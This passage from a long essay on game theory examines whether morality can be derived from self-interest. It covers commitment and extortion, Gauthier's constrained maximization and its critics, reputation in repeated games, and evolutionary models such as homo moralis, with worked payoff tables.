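These results support Hirshleifer's point that being willing to fight even when it does you more harm than good can benefit you if others know about it. The results depend partly on assumptions that favor honor, such as that agents gain reputation by losing bravely. The simulation also leaves out promises, so its honor agents could still be untrustworthy in business.

### The same reasoning rewards extortion

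Anger can also make an extortionist's threats credible, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to derive morality from the benefits of commitment. If the neighbor in the farmer example is the one with the temper, she can demand the sheep and threaten to burn the farmer's barn if he refuses. She would lose 5 by burning it and he would lose 8, but her rage at being refused would make burning it worth 6 to her. The farmer would rather lose 3 than 8, so he hands over the sheep. The numbers and the benefit of visible anger are the same as before, but now the extortionist gets that benefit.

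An experiment on angry faces suggests that people do give in to such demands. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of some money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The study had 870 online participants, according to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible*. Those making offers saw a written demand with a film clip of an angry or neutral face. When the demand was for half the money, the face made no difference, since a threat to reject less than half was already believable. When the demand was for 70 percent, the angry face drew higher offers. The experiment measured only whether people believed the anger, but that belief is enough for extortion to work.

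Moral scruples can even make threats less credible. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, observes that a military commander may be permitted to threaten disproportionate retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. But an enemy who knows that the commander would never do wrong won't believe the threat. A commander known to be vengeful could make the same threat and be believed.

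Commitment also becomes dangerous when both sides have it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. As Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment*, a driver who visibly removes the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do so, they crash. Suppose the farmer has a temper too, and refuses to hand over the sheep. The neighbor burns his barn, and he attacks her in return. Each loses 5 by attacking and 8 by being attacked, so each loses 13 over sheep worth 3. Derek Parfit described a similar standoff between two people on a desert island, involving a bomb and some coconuts.

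### Does honor include keeping one's word?

One reply is that honor means more than revenge. A man of honor also pays his debts and keeps his promises, so people who trust him can do business with him even where no court would enforce a contract. Handfield and Thrasher argue in *Two of a Kind* that norms of honor are a kind of morality because they serve a similar purpose, which is to stabilize cooperation by assuring people of how others will behave.

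The lending example supports part of this reply, since a dread of dishonor can guarantee repayment just as guilt can. But someone who always keeps his word also burns the barn after threatening to, so keeping one's word doesn't supply a rule against making extortionate threats. A particular honor code may contain such a rule, but the benefits of commitment don't explain why it does.

The insult experiments offer limited support. Southerners who had not been insulted gave way to a large man when he was 108 inches away, compared with 75 inches for northerners, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that people may be more polite where insults are dangerous. That would be a social benefit of honor, but being polite to avoid a fight is different from keeping a promise against one's own interest.

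A stronger reply is that people can often choose whom they deal with. Where they can leave easily, trustworthiness attracts partners, as when lenders look for borrowers who keep promises, and vengefulness drives partners away. But *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that commitment can be beneficial even without partner choice, by changing how one's existing partners behave. A herder can't easily move his pasture away from a violent neighbor, and a country can't move at all, so a neighbor with a visible temper can still extract tribute from them.

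## Gauthier's constrained maximization

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) deals with extortion by making fairness part of the disposition. Gauthier wanted to show that people who care nothing for one another would still have reason to keep fair agreements, and that this could be a foundation for morality.

Gauthier took the problem from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* against a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes relied on a government strong enough to force people to comply, but Gauthier wanted them to comply voluntarily. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's project, explains that he asked whether a rational person would be disposed to keep agreements, rather than whether each act of keeping one is rational. Whether a rational disposition makes each act rational too is a separate dispute.

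### Two kinds of maximizer

Gauthier's agents need not feel guilt, so the standard payoffs can again represent everything they care about. A straightforward maximizer always picks the act with the highest payoff, so he keeps an agreement only if doing so has a higher payoff than anything else he could do at that moment.

*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) quotes and then simplifies Gauthier's two-part definition of a constrained maximizer. First, she is prepared to follow a joint plan only if everyone's following it would leave her at least as well off as if everyone maximized individually, and nearly as well off as under a fair bargain. Second, she actually follows such a plan only if she expects to get more by doing her share, given how likely she thinks the others are to do theirs, than she would if nobody cooperated.

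In the prisoner's dilemma, the fair plan is for both players to cooperate. Suppose one player thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other will cooperate. Cooperating then gives her an expected 3.2, and defecting 5.2. A straightforward maximizer compares these and defects. A constrained maximizer compares 3.2 with the 2 she would get from mutual defection, and cooperates. With these payoffs, she cooperates whenever she thinks the chance is above 50 percent. If she is sure the other player will defect, she expects 0 from cooperating, so she defects too and gets 2.

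### What makes a bargain fair

Gauthier defines a fair bargain by how much each side gives up, in proportion to what it could have hoped for. Suppose two neighbors, Ann and Ben, can both gain by sharing a well. Ann's favorite arrangement would give her a gain of 60 and Ben nothing. Ben's favorite would give him a gain of 30 and Ann nothing. They can also settle on any mixture of the two. If they settle halfway between, Ann gains 30 and Ben gains 15, so each gives up half of what they could have hoped for. If they each gained 20, Ann would give up two thirds and Ben one third. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, picks the arrangement in which the largest of these proportions is as small as possible, which here is the one where Ann gains 30 and Ben gains 15.

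Such a rule would pass on any injustice in the starting point. Gauthier therefore adds a condition, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may improve their starting position by making someone else worse off. *Morals by Agreement* illustrates the need for this condition with masters who offer to free their slaves in return for continued service. The slaves will accept because the offer is better than slavery, but once free they have no reason to keep the bargain.

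The condition also covers the neighbor who demands the farmer's sheep and threatens to burn his barn. Without her, he would have both the sheep and the barn, so a constrained maximizer is not disposed to keep a promise to hand over the sheep. This disposition does not protect the farmer if she really would burn the barn.

It is less obvious why a self-interested person should insist on fairness. She would still gain from an unfair arrangement that gave her 2.5 if she would otherwise get 2. Gauthier replies that someone known to accept any profitable terms invites others to offer her bad ones. Her insistence on fairness is therefore also a commitment device, since it works by changing what others offer. But a person who could visibly commit to demanding more than a fair share would do better still, as long as others gave way. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*,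 notes that Gauthier's case for a cooperative disposition is logically independent of his view of which bargains are fair. The rest of the argument needs only the simple case in which both players cooperate.

### How constraint differs from kindness and prudence

Kindness changes what a person wants. If a kind borrower cares enough about the lender doing well, repaying is the best choice by her own goals, and a straightforward maximizer with those goals would also repay. Strong enough guilt has the same effect. A constrained maximizer needs neither kindness nor guilt to repay. She repays even though she would rather have 6 than 4, and even if she doesn't care at all what happens to the lender. Someone can also have unselfish goals without being constrained, like the promise-breaker who cares only about famine relief.

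Constrained maximization also differs from concern for reputation, which depends on future interactions. Even a straightforward maximizer may cooperate in a repeated game, but McClennen points out that the two types behave differently in the last round. With no future cooperation to protect, a straightforward maximizer defects, while a constrained maximizer still cooperates if she expects the other player to be constrained too.

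### The argument when everyone can see

Gauthier begins with people whose dispositions are transparent. Suppose a share *r* of the population is constrained, and people meet at random. A straightforward maximizer always gets 2, because constrained maximizers recognize him and defect. A constrained maximizer gets 4 when she meets another constrained maximizer and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 2*r*. She does better than he does unless she is the only one, in which case they do equally well.

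McClennen explains that a constrained maximizer benefits from the opportunities her disposition brings her, not from the choices she makes once she has them. She would get more from any particular deal by cheating, but a person disposed to cheat would never have been offered it.

People are not transparent, so Gauthier assumes they are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. If nobody could tell constrained maximizers from straightforward ones, constraint would bring no benefit.

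### How good recognition has to be

Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other. If they do, they cooperate; if not, both defect. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for another constrained maximizer. If she does, he exploits her; if not, both defect.

Everyone can count on 2, the payoff from mutual defection, and the rest is gains and losses. A constrained maximizer gains 2 in the share *rp* of her meetings in which she and another recognize each other. She loses 2 in the share (1 − *r*)*q* in which somebody exploits her. Her average is

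2 + 2*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximizer gains 4 each time he exploits someone, which happens in a share *rq* of his meetings. His average is

2 + 4*rq*.

Constraint pays when the first average is larger than the second, that is, when 2*rp* > 2(1 − *r*)*q* + 4*rq*. This simplifies to *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest *q* they can afford if *p* is 0.9 |
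|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 101 | 0.009 |

An example with ten meetings helps show why a small minority of constrained maximizers struggles. When half the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer meets five others like her and gains 2*p* from each on average, for a total of 10*p*. She also meets five straightforward maximizers and loses 2*q* to each, for a total of 10*q*. A straightforward maximizer gains 4*q* from each of the five constrained maximizers he meets, for a total of 20*q*. The constrained maximizer therefore does better only if 10*p* − 10*q* exceeds 20*q*, which means *p*/*q* must exceed 3.

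When only one person in ten is constrained, she can gain 2*p* from one meeting but stands to lose 18*q* from nine chances of being cheated. A straightforward maximizer gains only 4*q*, because he rarely meets anyone to exploit. For her to do better than he does, 2*p* must now exceed 22*q*, so the ratio of *p* to *q* must exceed 11. The ratio is this high mostly because of her own losses to the other nine.

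The formula also gives the share of the population that must already be constrained for constraint to be the better strategy. That share is more than half if *p* is three times *q*, and more than a fifth if *p* is six times *q*. If *p* is no more than twice *q*, constraint is never the better strategy. So if the more successful type spreads, constrained maximizers take over when their share starts above the threshold and die out when it starts below. Frank's model ends in a lasting mix because cooperators stop checking when cheats become rare, an effect Gauthier excludes by treating *p* and *q* as fixed.

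The derivation leaves out the case in which one constrained maximizer recognizes another who fails to recognize her. She cooperates and he defects, so he exploits her by accident. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) extends Gauthier's argument to allow for this. With the standard payoffs, these accidents do constrained maximizers no harm on average. The two get 6 and 0, an average of 3, which is more than the 2 each would have got if neither had recognized the other.

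If each person judges independently, the break-even formula stays the same, but *p* now stands for the chance that one constrained maximizer recognizes another. If people also judge both types equally well, then to pass the break-even point they have to be right more than 75 percent of the time when half the population is constrained, and more than about 92 percent of the time when a tenth is.

A constrained maximizer who knows these odds can avoid being exploited, but only by giving up cooperation. Suppose that a tenth of the population is constrained and she judges correctly 75 percent of the time. Of the people who look constrained to her, only a quarter actually are. The chance that such a person will cooperate is well below 50 percent, so by Gauthier's definition she defects. Everyone then gets 2, so her disposition makes no difference.

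According to Sugden's *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Gauthier supplemented the mathematics with informal speculation about how translucent people are and how many are constrained. He conceded that in a world of Fooles "it would not pay to be a constrained maximizer," but thought that people living among reasonably just neighbors have reason to be just themselves. His case for justice therefore depends on what people's neighbors are like, so it gives a reasonable account of how a fairly honest society could stay honest but does poorly at explaining how one could begin.

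### One newcomer or two choosers

Gauthier's calculation takes *r* as given. He imagines a person who treats everyone else's disposition as fixed and works out which disposition would be best for her. Franssen objects that this describes a single actor entering a population of people who only follow rules. If two rational people each choose a disposition, neither can treat the other's as fixed, and Franssen finds that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

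The standard payoffs show what goes wrong. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.3, so that constraint breaks even when half the population is constrained. Your average payoff from each pair of dispositions is as follows:

| | The other is constrained | The other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **You are constrained** | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| **You are straightforward** | 3.2 | 2 |

You do better by making the same choice as the other person. If they choose constraint, for example, you get 3.8 by choosing it too and 3.2 by choosing straightforward maximization. Mutual constraint and mutual straightforward maximization are therefore both stable, and you should choose constraint only if you think the other person is at least 50% likely to choose it. But their choice depends in the same way on what they expect you to do. This is still an improvement on the original dilemma, in which mutual cooperation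 was not stable.

Gauthier's partial reply is that nobody has to actually choose a disposition. He described the choice as a heuristic device for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition be the one that serves its owner best. Mintoff doubts that this is enough. If a rational person must treat other people's acts as responding to expectations about her own, it seems inconsistent to treat their dispositions as fixed when judging hers. Mintoff still thinks the idea behind Gauthier's argument is sound, and he tries to rebuild the argument by treating every choice, including the choice of a disposition, as dependent on what others are expected to choose.

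Franssen's objection has much less force against a claim about selection. Evolution works on populations of individuals who do not choose their dispositions, so Gauthier's calculation fits evolution better than the case he wrote it for. The threshold still applies, however, so a few constrained maximizers in a large population of straightforward maximizers would do worse than their neighbors.

### When each waits for the other

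Two constrained maximizers may fail to cooperate even if they recognize each other perfectly. Each is disposed to cooperate if she expects the other to, but as Mintoff explains, it doesn't follow that either will expect it. Their dispositions are equally consistent with both expecting cooperation and cooperating, and with both expecting defection and defecting.

An obvious repair is to redefine a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with all and only constrained maximizers. This gives the right result but is circular. To tell whether Ben is a constrained maximizer, Ann has to know whether he cooperates with constrained maximizers, and she can't know who they are until she knows what the term means.

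The philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed a different test. Ann could cooperate with anyone who would repay the loan in the lending example. The borrower there moves second, knowing that the lender has already trusted him. This test isn't circular, and it excludes straightforward maximizers. However, Mintoff describes a person who always repays loans but never makes them, because he fears that others will cheat him. When he and Ann choose at the same time, he defects. Ann knows that he passes the test, so she cooperates and gets 0.

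Sugden's work suggests a more thorough answer. He describes two footballers on the same team who must choose, without speaking, which way to play a pass. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 percent chance if both go right, and no chance if they split up. Both should obviously go right. Yet a player who asks only what he should do, given what he expects of his teammate, can't reach that conclusion, because going right is best only if his teammate goes right too. The players can solve the problem if each asks what they should do together and then does his part.

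Gauthier discussed such games in 1975 and proposed that when one stable outcome is better for everyone than any other, each player should do their part in it. He regarded this principle as a natural addition to ordinary individual reasoning. Sugden argues that individual reasoning cannot support it, and that Gauthier should have applied constrained maximization to these games as well. On this reading, a constrained maximizer thinks as a member of a team whose members have struck a fair bargain. Two such people who recognize each other would settle on the outcome that is better for both. But this reading requires Gauthier to begin with people who already reason as "we," which departs further from ordinary maximizing than he admitted.

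The coordination problem is also smaller when people can talk. Two people who know each other to be constrained maximizers can coordinate through a promise to cooperate, which there would be little reason to trust from a straightforward maximizer. If Ann says she will cooperate and Ben believes her, he will cooperate, and once Ann expects him to, she will too. Since Gauthier was mainly concerned with agreements, coordination is a less serious difficulty for him than recognition.

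### People who always cooperate

Gauthier compares only two dispositions, and his conclusion might change if he included others, such as unconditional cooperation. A constrained maximizer who meets an unconditional cooperator expects cooperation, so she cooperates and gets 4. She could have got 6 by defecting, and her constraint gained her nothing, because the other person would have cooperated anyway.

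The philosopher Peter Danielson explored this in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote players as short computer programs that could inspect each other's rules, and had them play against one another. One of his players, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only when it has to do so in order to get the other player's cooperation. It therefore cooperates with constrained maximizers and with its own kind, and exploits unconditional cooperators. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and constrained maximizers cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them, the payoffs to the player named on the left are:

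| | Meets constrained | Meets reciprocal | Meets unconditional | Meets straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Unconditional** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Straightforward** | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximizer, and does better whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator. Gauthier holds that the rational disposition is the one that serves its owner best, so by his standard reciprocal cooperation should be more rational than constrained maximization. Danielson accepted this conclusion, although it means that the most successful player exploits the unconditional cooperator, the most innocent player.

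Exploiting unconditional cooperators can even help protect cooperation. Among constrained maximizers, unconditional cooperators get 4 like everyone else, so nothing stops their numbers from drifting upward. Once they make up more than half the population, a newly arrived straightforward maximizer averages more than 4, because he gets 6 from each of them. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by exploiting unconditional cooperators, which makes unconditional cooperation a losing strategy.

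Gauthier could answer that exploiting someone who would have made a fair bargain is unfair, but that is a moral reason, and he set out to derive morality from self-interest. He could better answer that constrained maximizers might refuse to deal with anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator would then lose 2 each time it met a constrained maximizer and gain 2 each time it met an unconditional cooperator, so it would do worse wherever constrained maximizers outnumbered unconditional cooperators. But the constrained maximizer would also lose 2 with each refusal, so a rival who didn't refuse would do better than she did. This is a familiar problem for any punishment that harms the punisher.

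In larger groups, constrained maximizers can also be too tolerant. Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, constructs a three-person dilemma in which two players are constrained and the third is not. If nobody cooperates, each gets 2. If the two constrained players cooperate while the third defects, the two cooperators get 3 each, so by Gauthier's definition they cooperate. Each of them has a reason to stay constrained, because if one stopped cooperating, the other would get only 1 by continuing and so would stop too. But the third player has no such reason to be constrained, since the other two cooperate whatever he does. Sobel uses the case to show that an agreement can remain worthwhile for the people who keep it without excluding those who don't.

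### The later view: cooperation as rational in itself

Gauthier eventually gave up maximizing as the basis of rational choice. Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's 2022 essay collection of the same name, traces the change. In *Morals by Agreement*, constraint was rational because being disposed to it maximized a person's own expected payoff. In later essays such as "Twenty-Five On," Gauthier argues that maximizing is the wrong standard when people interact, and that rational people instead do their part in a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players could have had 4 instead of 2.

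Pareto optimality alone would allow one player to get 6 while the other gets 0, since the exploiter would lose from any change. Gauthier therefore keeps a requirement of fairness, now called maximin proportional gain. Each person receives some share of their possible gain, and the requirement is to make the smallest share as large as it can be. In the example of the well, this again gives Ann 30 and Ben 15, because each then receives half of their possible gain.

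The later view also allows for reasons not based on personal benefit. Gauthier compares morality with friendship. A life with friends is good for a person, but someone who does things for friends only when it benefits him is not a friend and can't have that life. Gauthier likewise thinks that only people who treat a promise as a reason in its own right can have the benefits of a moral life. Frank had reached a similar conclusion about honesty through psychology.

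This restatement avoids Franssen's objection in its original form, because nobody has to calculate which disposition to adopt. But Gauthier largely gives up the earlier argument's ambition of persuading straightforward maximizers by their own standard. He can still tell them that two people who both aim at a fair, Pareto-optimal outcome do better than two who both maximize. A straightforward maximizer can agree and reply that he would do better still by defecting on someone who follows Gauthier's advice. On the later view, he is irrational to defect, but anyone who cooperates with him still gets 0.

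## Reputation and assortment as rival explanations

Frank and Gauthier both assume that people can tell, at least roughly, what kind of person they are dealing with. Two other explanations of cooperation don't need that assumption. One is that people keep their word because they could lose future business by cheating. The other is that cooperators tend to meet other cooperators, through family ties or shared communities, and so do well even if nobody can recognize them.

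### Binmore's objection to visible dispositions

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accuses Frank and Gauthier of the same mistake, which is to think that people can reliably signal how they are disposed to act. He calls this the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and objects that any newspaper is full of examples of successful deceit.

Gauthier's argument also has a logical difficulty. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, your choice has no effect on the other player's. If the other player can see your disposition before choosing, your disposition does affect their choice, but then you are playing a different game, with an earlier stage in which you reveal your dispositions. Gauthier could accept this, because his argument was always about that larger game. But it means he hasn't shown cooperation to be rational in the original dilemma, and his argument depends on whether people can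 read each other's dispositions.

Newspaper stories can't settle that question. They show that some liars succeed, but Frank and Gauthier both accept this, and their theories allow for some mistakes.

Binmore says that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, but that only a tiny fraction will regularly make large ones. He traces the habit of making small sacrifices to ancestral groups in which everyone was some kind of relative. He explains cooperation beyond that by people's repeated dealings with one another.

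### How repetition makes honesty pay

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance *w* that they will play again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy GRIM.

If you cheat a partner who plays GRIM, you get 6 instead of 4 in this round, a gain of 2. After that you both defect, so you get 2 instead of 4 in each later round, a loss of 2 each time. Cheating therefore leaves you no better off if you expect at least one more round. If the chance of another round is always *w*, the expected number of further rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), which is 1 when *w* is 0.5. So permanent retaliation sustains cooperation between two entirely selfish players whenever *w* is at least 0.5.

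This is one case of the folk theorem, which describes all the outcomes that self-interested players can sustain in a repeated game. These include mutual cooperation, so repetition can sustain honesty, but they also include mutual defection, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate.

Evolution or custom has to select among these outcomes, and the result isn't always nice. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous when it won a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran among 63 computer programs. But in a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore reports that when another researcher reran the evolutionary version, tit-for-tat ended up with only about a sixth of the population. In simulations that began with the 26 simplest programs, the unforgiving GRIM usually ended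 up with more than half. Longer runs that allowed mutation favored "mean machines," which begin by defecting and start to cooperate only if the other player defects too. Two mean machines get 2 each in the first round and 4 each from then on, but a mean machine gets 6 in every round against an unconditional cooperator.

People other than the victim can punish a cheater. Binmore imagines a society of three people in which two play each period while the third watches, and anyone who cheats faces defection from their next partner. When one member dies, a newcomer, Olive, takes his place and plays Adam first. Adam could try to exploit her, but Eve is watching and would punish him later. Reputation can protect strangers this way if other people see or hear about the cheating.

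Secrecy weakens all of these arrangements. If your partner has only a one in ten chance of discovering that you cheated, you still gain 2 now, but your expected loss falls to a tenth of what it was. Honesty is then the better choice only if you expect at least ten more rounds, which requires a *w* of about 0.91. If there is no chance of discovery, no amount of repetition is enough, so the bookkeeper in Frank's restaurant is free to falsify the accounts.

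### Habits learned from repeated games

Somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, although they have no future dealings to protect. Binmore argues that they are following a rule that works in daily life, where people deal with each other repeatedly. He cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who had the Orma, an East African people, play a game in which players contribute to a shared pot. Her assistants immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for schools and similar projects. Villagers strictly enforce contributions to a real harambee, but the players contributed generously even though the game had no such enforcement.

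If Binmore is right, people should stop cooperating once they learn that the game isn't like daily life. Two surveys of experiments on shared projects found that about 90 percent of participants end up contributing nothing. Binmore sees the same kind of learning in attitudes to tax. A head of the US tax agency reported that the share of the public who thought cheating acceptable had risen from 11 to 17 percent in five years, and said that honest people come to feel like chumps when they see others cheating. Frank treats paying his taxes as an investment in his honesty, while Binmore thinks that without audits the money for public services would soon run out.

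A much-cited experiment by Ernst Fehr and colleagues seemed to show that people reciprocate because they like to. Employers who offered high wages got more effort from their workers, even though the workers could have taken the money and shirked. Binmore looked at the final rounds, when the workers had no later wages to protect, and found that they put in the least possible effort in 16 of 26 cases. That supports him, but in the other ten cases people reciprocated with nothing to gain.

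Binmore's own model of such a market needs a few sincere people. It has eight employers and nine workers, and each has a one in eight chance of being a reciprocator. Reciprocators pay high wages or work hard until someone cheats, and then stop for good. The others care only about money, but they copy the reciprocators until the last periods because cheating would end the high wages and hard work they still hope to benefit from. A few sincere people can therefore lead many others to act honestly out of self-interest. The model doesn't explain why there are any sincere people. Binmore suspects that everyday norms have conditioned them more heavily than the rest of us, while Frank would say that they have a conscience.

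### Generosity as a safe bet

Calculated honesty has the most trouble explaining why people are generous to those they don't expect to meet again, as when a traveler tips in a distant town. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that selection for reciprocity in repeated dealings would produce this behavior, because nobody can be certain that an encounter is the last.

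You lose much more by mistaking a repeated encounter for a one-shot one than by making the opposite mistake. Suppose that repeated encounters last ten rounds and that your partner plays tit-for-tat. If you cooperate in a one-shot encounter, you give up 2. If you defect throughout a repeated encounter, you get 6 once and 2 nine times, a total of 24. You could have had 40 by cooperating, so you lose 16. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in nine, or about 11 percent.

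To test whether selection would produce such a rule, Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The program paired agents at random for either a one-shot or a repeated prisoner's dilemma and gave each agent a noisy numerical cue that tended to be higher in repeated games. Agents combined the cue with the overall frequency of each kind of game to judge as accurately as they could which kind they were in, then chose between tit-for-tat and permanent defection. Agents in the first generation almost never cooperated when they believed the game was one-shot, but this tendency could evolve.

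In the runs below, cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3, and half of the games were one-shot. The cue gap is the number of standard deviations between the average cues for the two kinds of game, so a larger gap makes the games easier to tell apart.

| Cue gap | Average rounds in a repeated game | Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Cooperation despite that belief |
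|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 16% | 87% |
| 2 | 10 | 16% | 96% |
| 3 | 10 | 7% | 47% |

In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe a game was one-shot could evolve. They evolved to need so much that, in a typical example, they cooperated in about 60 percent of one-shot games and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones.

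These agents inherit a tendency to be generous even when they believe it won't benefit them, so the theory resembles Frank's in explaining a real motive rather than shrewd calculation. But the benefit comes from later rounds with the same partner, and nobody has to detect the motive.

The restriction to two strategies matters. Suppose an agent could defect once and then make amends by cooperating. In a repeated game against tit-for-tat, with the standard payoffs, it would get 6, then 0 while its partner retaliated, then 4 in every later round. Its total would be only 2 less than if it had cooperated from the start, and it would gain the same amount by defecting in a one-shot game. Such an agent should defect whenever a one-shot game is more likely than a repeated one, so it would no longer be generous in those cases. Guilt of the kind Trivers described would make this strategy easier, because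 it helps cheats win back their partners. The strategy fails against partners who never forgive, such as those playing GRIM. Delton and colleagues found that generosity still evolved when they replaced tit-for-tat with GRIM and added accidental defections. Their explanation is therefore strongest where relationships are hard to repair.

Matthew Zefferman challenged the theory in 2014 with four simulations of his own. According to Delton and Krasnow (2014), he concluded that one-shot cooperation requires cultural selection, in which people learn norms and the more successful norms spread. Delton and Krasnow reply that nothing so complex is needed, because although you may never again see a man you meet at an airport, you lose little by treating him well and could lose much more by treating him badly. Another difficulty is that, in the models behind a research talk called *Super-additive cooperation*,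 neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation on its own when people can choose how much to cooperate, not just whether to.

### How material success selects preferences

The second rival explanation doesn't depend on future dealings. It uses a method economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In this approach, people act to satisfy their preferences, their actions produce material payoffs, and the preferences that lead to higher payoffs spread. Frank's model of conscience follows the same pattern.

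The results depend on whether people can see each other's preferences. In an ultimatum game over ten coins, suppose a selfish responder would accept 1 coin and a fair-minded one would refuse anything below 4. Proposers who can tell them apart offer 1 to the selfish responder and 4 to the fair-minded one, so the fair-minded responder earns more. Proposers who can't tell them apart, and who believe that nearly all responders are selfish, offer everyone 1. The fair-minded responder refuses and gets nothing.

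Alger and Weibull (2012) explain in *Homo Moralis* that when people meet at random, selection usually favors something other than pure selfishness if they know each other's preferences, and selfishness if they don't. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that with hidden preferences and random meetings, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, at least in games with a finite number of options. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means everyone defects, however they feel about defecting.

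### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull keep preferences hidden but let similar people meet more often than they would by chance. They measure this assortment with σ, a number between 0 and 1. For instance, each person might meet someone of her own type with probability σ and otherwise meet a random member of the population. Suppose each child copies the character of one parent at random. If a girl copied a rare trait from her mother, there is a 50 percent chance that her brother copied their mother too, so σ between siblings is 0.5.

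Alger and Weibull then ask which preferences would resist a small number of newcomers of any other type. The answer is a mixture of selfishness and a particular kind of morality. Let *x* be what you do, *y* what the other person does, and π(*x*, *y*) your material payoff. A person whom Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* maximizes

(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*).

The first part is what you actually get, and the second is what you would get if the other person did the same as you. The weight κ, the degree of morality, is 0 for a purely selfish person and 1 for someone who asks only what would happen if everybody behaved like that. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls that his mother liked to ask this question and that he would silently go over his objections.

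With the standard payoffs, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 to homo moralis and defecting is worth 6(1 − κ) + 2κ, or 6 − 4κ, so she cooperates if κ is above 0.5. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 4κ and defecting is worth 2, so the threshold is again 0.5.

The main result is that the stable degree of morality, κ, equals the degree of assortment, σ. To see why, suppose everyone in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates and gets 4, and a few defectors arrive. A defector meets another defector with probability σ and gets 2, and otherwise meets a cooperator and gets 6, for an average of 6 − 4σ. Homo moralis values defecting at 6 − 4κ. When κ = σ, she therefore chooses as if she were working out how well a rare newcomer would do, so a newcomer can't find a better strategy than the one she already uses.

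| Degree of assortment (σ) | Rare defector among cooperators, who get 4 | Rare cooperator among defectors, who get 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |

When σ is above 0.5, cooperators can resist defectors and spread from very small numbers. This is an advantage over Frank's and Gauthier's models, which have trouble explaining how the first cooperators survived.

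However, 0.5 is a high threshold, since even siblings only just reach it. It is lower when people can help each other a lot while giving up little. With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers your payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 4. If it raised the other player's by 20, the threshold would be 0.1. In some games, cooperation also increases gradually with κ. In Alger and Weibull's own example, where the payoffs are 7, 5, 3 and 2 instead of 6, 4, 2 and 0, homo moralis begins to cooperate some of the time when κ passes 0.25 and always cooperates once κ reaches two thirds.

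### A counterexample and a repair

In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) found that the published theorem is incorrect as stated. In their counterexample, two people each choose how much effort to put into a joint project, and the higher effort counts for more. With σ at 0.5, a population of homo moralis settles on an effort of 1.5, and each person earns 3.75. A newcomer who tosses a coin to choose between 1.45 and 1.55 earns about 3.751, so coin-tossers can invade.

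Homo moralis misses this opportunity because she imagines both people doing the same thing. She considers what would happen if both put in 1.45, or if both put in 1.55. But two coin-tossers often put in different amounts of effort, and their extra earnings come from those cases.

Akdeniz and colleagues consider this a fairly minor failure and repair the theorem by restricting it to newcomers whose preferences are concave around the equilibrium. This excludes people who like two levels of effort equally but dislike the levels in between.

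A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes both members of a pair behave alike, although in some tasks they would do better to divide the work. Suppose two people keep watch, and only the more alert one makes a difference. Each person's payoff is four times the higher of the two efforts, minus the square of that person's own effort. Let σ again be 0.5, and let chance decide who takes the lead. In a pair of homo moralis, the leader puts in 2 and the other puts in 1. The second person's effort is wasted, but she makes it because she considers what would happen if both did as she does. On average they earn 5.5. An ordinary altruist, who adds half of the other person's payoff to her own, puts in 3 when she leads and 0 when she doesn't. A few altruists in a population of homo moralis would average 6.5, and so could invade.

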